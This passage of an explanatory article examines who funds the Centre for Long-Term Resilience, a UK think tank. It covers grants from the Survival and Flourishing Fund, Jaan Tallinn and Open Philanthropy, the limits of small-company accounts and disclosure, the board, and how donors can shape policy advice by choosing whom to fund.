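The accounts for the year to 30 November 2025 were due by 31 August 2026 and would be the first to cover a full year of the grant. No figures from them are confirmed. Liabilities would be the most useful figure, because a fall in them would suggest that CLTR was spending its advance payments faster than donors replaced them.

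### What small-company accounts leave out

CLTR's public accounts don't show how much it received or spent in a year, or who funded it. They also include no auditor's opinion, because CLTR filed them as "total exemption full", the Companies House label for the accounts of a small company that uses its audit exemption.

Data sites sometimes fill these gaps with guesses. Endole classes CLTR as a "micro" company with turnover under £1 million and a balance sheet under £500,000. The turnover band is not reliable evidence, because Endole also marks CLTR's turnover as unreported and CLTR's total assets were nearly eight times the £500,000 limit.

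CLTR would have to publish more about its finances if it were a charity. The Charity Commission, for example, gives the Center on Long-Term Risk's income and spending for each year and breaks down the income by type. In 2024, donations and legacies made up £2.27 million of that charity's £2.31 million income. The figures don't include donors' names.

### Known grants by donor

A list of CLTR's donors therefore has to start from grant announcements. One of the largest entries, the $829,000 recommended for CLTR through SFF's process in late 2023, needs correcting because the funders meant to pay nearly twice as much.

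The recommenders recommended $60,000 from Jaan Tallinn. However, CLTR had already been awarded a speculation grant of $577,000, and under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) rules a larger early grant replaces the recommendation. CLTR also had $226,500 from Tallinn through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own recommenders, whose awards SFF listed in the same table. This brought Tallinn's funding to $803,500. With $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute, the total was $1,572,500.

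SFF's reported total supports this reading. It said that early grants in that round, together with Tallinn's separate gift to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, exceeded the recommendations by $2.51 million. The table's rows add up to that figure only if CLTR's early grant replaced the $60,000, putting CLTR $517,000 over its recommendation.

The table below counts each sum once, under the person or body that supplied it.

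| Source of the money | When | Amount counted | How it is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | Both 2021 rounds, late 2023, 2024, 2025 | $4,085,000 | Uses the $577,000 early grant for 2023; omits the $38,000 matching pledge of 2025 |
| Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | 2023 | $226,500 | Additional to SFF's recommendation |
| SFF, funder not confirmed | First half of 2022 | $908,000 | Amount from secondary records |
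| Future of Life Institute, through SFF | Late 2023 | $769,000 | Kept separate from Tallinn's money |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2024 | £4,000,000 ($5,119,000) | All three years; omits matching funds |
| Unnamed private foundation | In the 2022 annual report | Over £1 million (about $1.2 million) | A minimum |
| Sentinel Bio | February 2025 | $400,000 | For one project |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | April 2021 | $100,000 | Pooled donations |
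| Powoki Foundation | In the 2022 annual report | $100,000 | Date of payment unknown |
| **Total** | | **About $12.9 million** | |

The table omits Founders Pledge and the Centre for Effective Altruism because they forwarded SFF money that it already includes. Founders Pledge's members may also have given their own money, but no amount is known.

About 45% of the total came through SFF's process and 40% from Open Philanthropy. Tallinn's confirmed money, including the Lightspeed grant, makes up 33%. If he also paid for the 2022 award, his share rises to 40%, about the same as Open Philanthropy's. Unknown gifts would lower all these percentages. Matching funds would raise Open Philanthropy's share to about 44% if CLTR raised £3 million in new gifts and claimed the full match. The increase is small because each matched pound also requires a pound from someone else.

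CLTR's main known source of funding changed after 2023. About 72% of the known money awarded up to the end of that year came through SFF. Open Philanthropy has since become the largest source,
providing about 72% of the known money awarded from 2024 onward through a single decision. CLTR had several donors in both periods.

None of these percentages is a share of CLTR's income in a particular year. The $973,000 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 award that remained after the early grant had to go through Founders Pledge, and probably reached CLTR after its financial year closed on 30 November. If so, counting the whole award as income for that year would overstate that year's income by $973,000 and understate the next year's. Counting all £4 million of Open Philanthropy's grant under 2024 would cause a larger distortion.

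Payment can also be slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund notes in its 2025 announcement that grantees may change the charity that receives their money. A grantee that has to find a new charity could wait months for an award that looks settled in the table.

The accounts provide a rough check on the list of known awards. Awards up to the end of 2023 total about £4.5 million, and CLTR had £2.76 million left in November 2023. If donors had paid everything by then, CLTR would have spent about £1.8 million in its first four years, which is plausible for a team that had reached only eight people. The list may omit smaller gifts, but there is no sign of another donor as large as Open Philanthropy in those years.

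### What CLTR discloses, and when

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's donations page refers readers to its annual reports for details of its funders. CLTR published its report for 2023 on 11 November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report*, which preserves a copy of the announcement. The report for 2024 followed in September 2025. A delay of nine or ten months is common for annual reports, but policy can move faster. CLTR contributed to the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and anyone relying on its annual reports to learn who was funding it then had to wait a year.

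CLTR announced its biggest grant more quickly, after about two months. Few think tanks' donors are so easy to look up. SFF's tables are also public, so a patient reader can reconstruct most of CLTR's known funding without CLTR's help.

The main exception is the foundation that the EA Forum's page on CLTR describes but doesn't name. Its support of more than £1 million is at least 9% of the known total, and was a much larger share of CLTR's funding at the time.

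CLTR has no known rating from Who Funds You?, a British project that grades think tanks on how openly they name their funders. The project covers only some think tanks, so the lack of a rating doesn't reflect badly on CLTR. An unnamed donor of this size and the lack of a public income figure would probably both lower its grade in any similar assessment.

### Directors and controllers

A seat on CLTR's board could give a donor formal power over the think tank, but Companies House records show no director with a role at a known funder. The directors' listed occupations include consultant, foreign policy adviser, researcher and AI policy specialist. Three early directors, Niel Bowerman, Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson, joined the board in 2020 and had all left by February 2024.

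This is fairly weak evidence, because the register gives directors' occupations but not their employers. It wouldn't show that a "consultant" had a foundation as a client, for example. Names can also suggest a link where there is no evidence of one. Endole connects Richard Parr, a director since 2023, with a company called Longview Inc. Ltd, but nothing links that company to the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy.

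British companies must also report their "persons with significant control", usually people who hold more than a quarter of the votes or can appoint most of the board. Endole lists changes in 2024 for two of CLTR's own directors. Gabriella Overödder became a controller in November, and the co-founder Sophie Dannreuther stopped being one in December. No funder appears in these filings, so there is no sign that donors influence CLTR through voting rights.

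### Influence without instructions

Donors can affect the advice that ministers hear by choosing whom to fund, even if they have no votes and no opinion about a particular report.

Suppose ten small groups advise the government on AI. Some worry most about lost jobs, some about unfair decisions on welfare claims, and some about catastrophes. A few very rich donors share the worry about catastrophes and fund only the groups focused on them. Three years later, those groups have fifteen staff each and can answer every consultation, while the others have two or three staff. Every adviser is sincere and no donor has asked anyone to change a word, but officials hear much more about catastrophes than they would have without the donations.

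Parts of CLTR's record fit this picture. Its staff almost doubled in a year, and its main donors chose it at least partly because it works on what they care about. Open Philanthropy's entry places the grant within its focus areas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's page for its 2026 round includes guidance from Tallinn on his philanthropic priorities, so applicants know what the funder wants before they apply. There is no comparable evidence that officials in Whitehall stopped listening to groups with other concerns because CLTR had more staff, or that a policy would have been different without the grants.

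The donors also have a fair defence. People generally give to organisations they agree with, and a rule against doing so would leave most think tanks without money. CLTR was working on extreme risks before its first known grant, so its donors probably found an organisation that already shared their concerns rather than creating one. Officials can also ignore its advice. This defence works well against the charge that donors bought CLTR's opinions, but less well against the worry about selection, which assumes that the opinions are sincere.

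CLTR's two large donors, Tallinn and Good Ventures, have separate fortunes, so if one stopped giving because of a bad year in the markets, the other might carry on. But they share a worldview, and both could lose interest at once if CLTR's researchers concluded that the extreme risks from AI were much smaller than they had thought. Having two donors offers little more protection against that than having one.

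As its main safeguard, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) requires donors to accept in writing, before they give, that they have no influence over "the outcomes of our work". If a donor later complains about a paper, staff can point to that agreement. But the rule covers outcomes, so a donor can follow it and still choose which subject to fund, as Sentinel Bio did with AI-enabled biology. CLTR's donations page doesn't include the wording that donors sign or the consequences of breaking the agreement.

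The form of the main grants gives CLTR's independence more practical protection. Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant announcement includes both Open Philanthropy's three-year commitment and CLTR's statement that it is "independent and non-partisan", and the commitment supports that statement. If CLTR had published a paper in early 2025 that Open Philanthropy's staff disliked, it would still have had more than two years of promised general support. Publishing the same paper would have been riskier if the grant had come up for renewal every year.

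That protection weakens as the grant runs out. By the spring of 2027 CLTR will have only months of the money left, and about fifteen people may depend on what replaces it. An adviser who is thinking of criticising a policy that the funder supports will know this. The written rule offers little protection here, because a funder can decline to renew a grant without breaking any promise. The rule also had no effect on the donors' original choice of CLTR over other groups, which they made before they signed anything.
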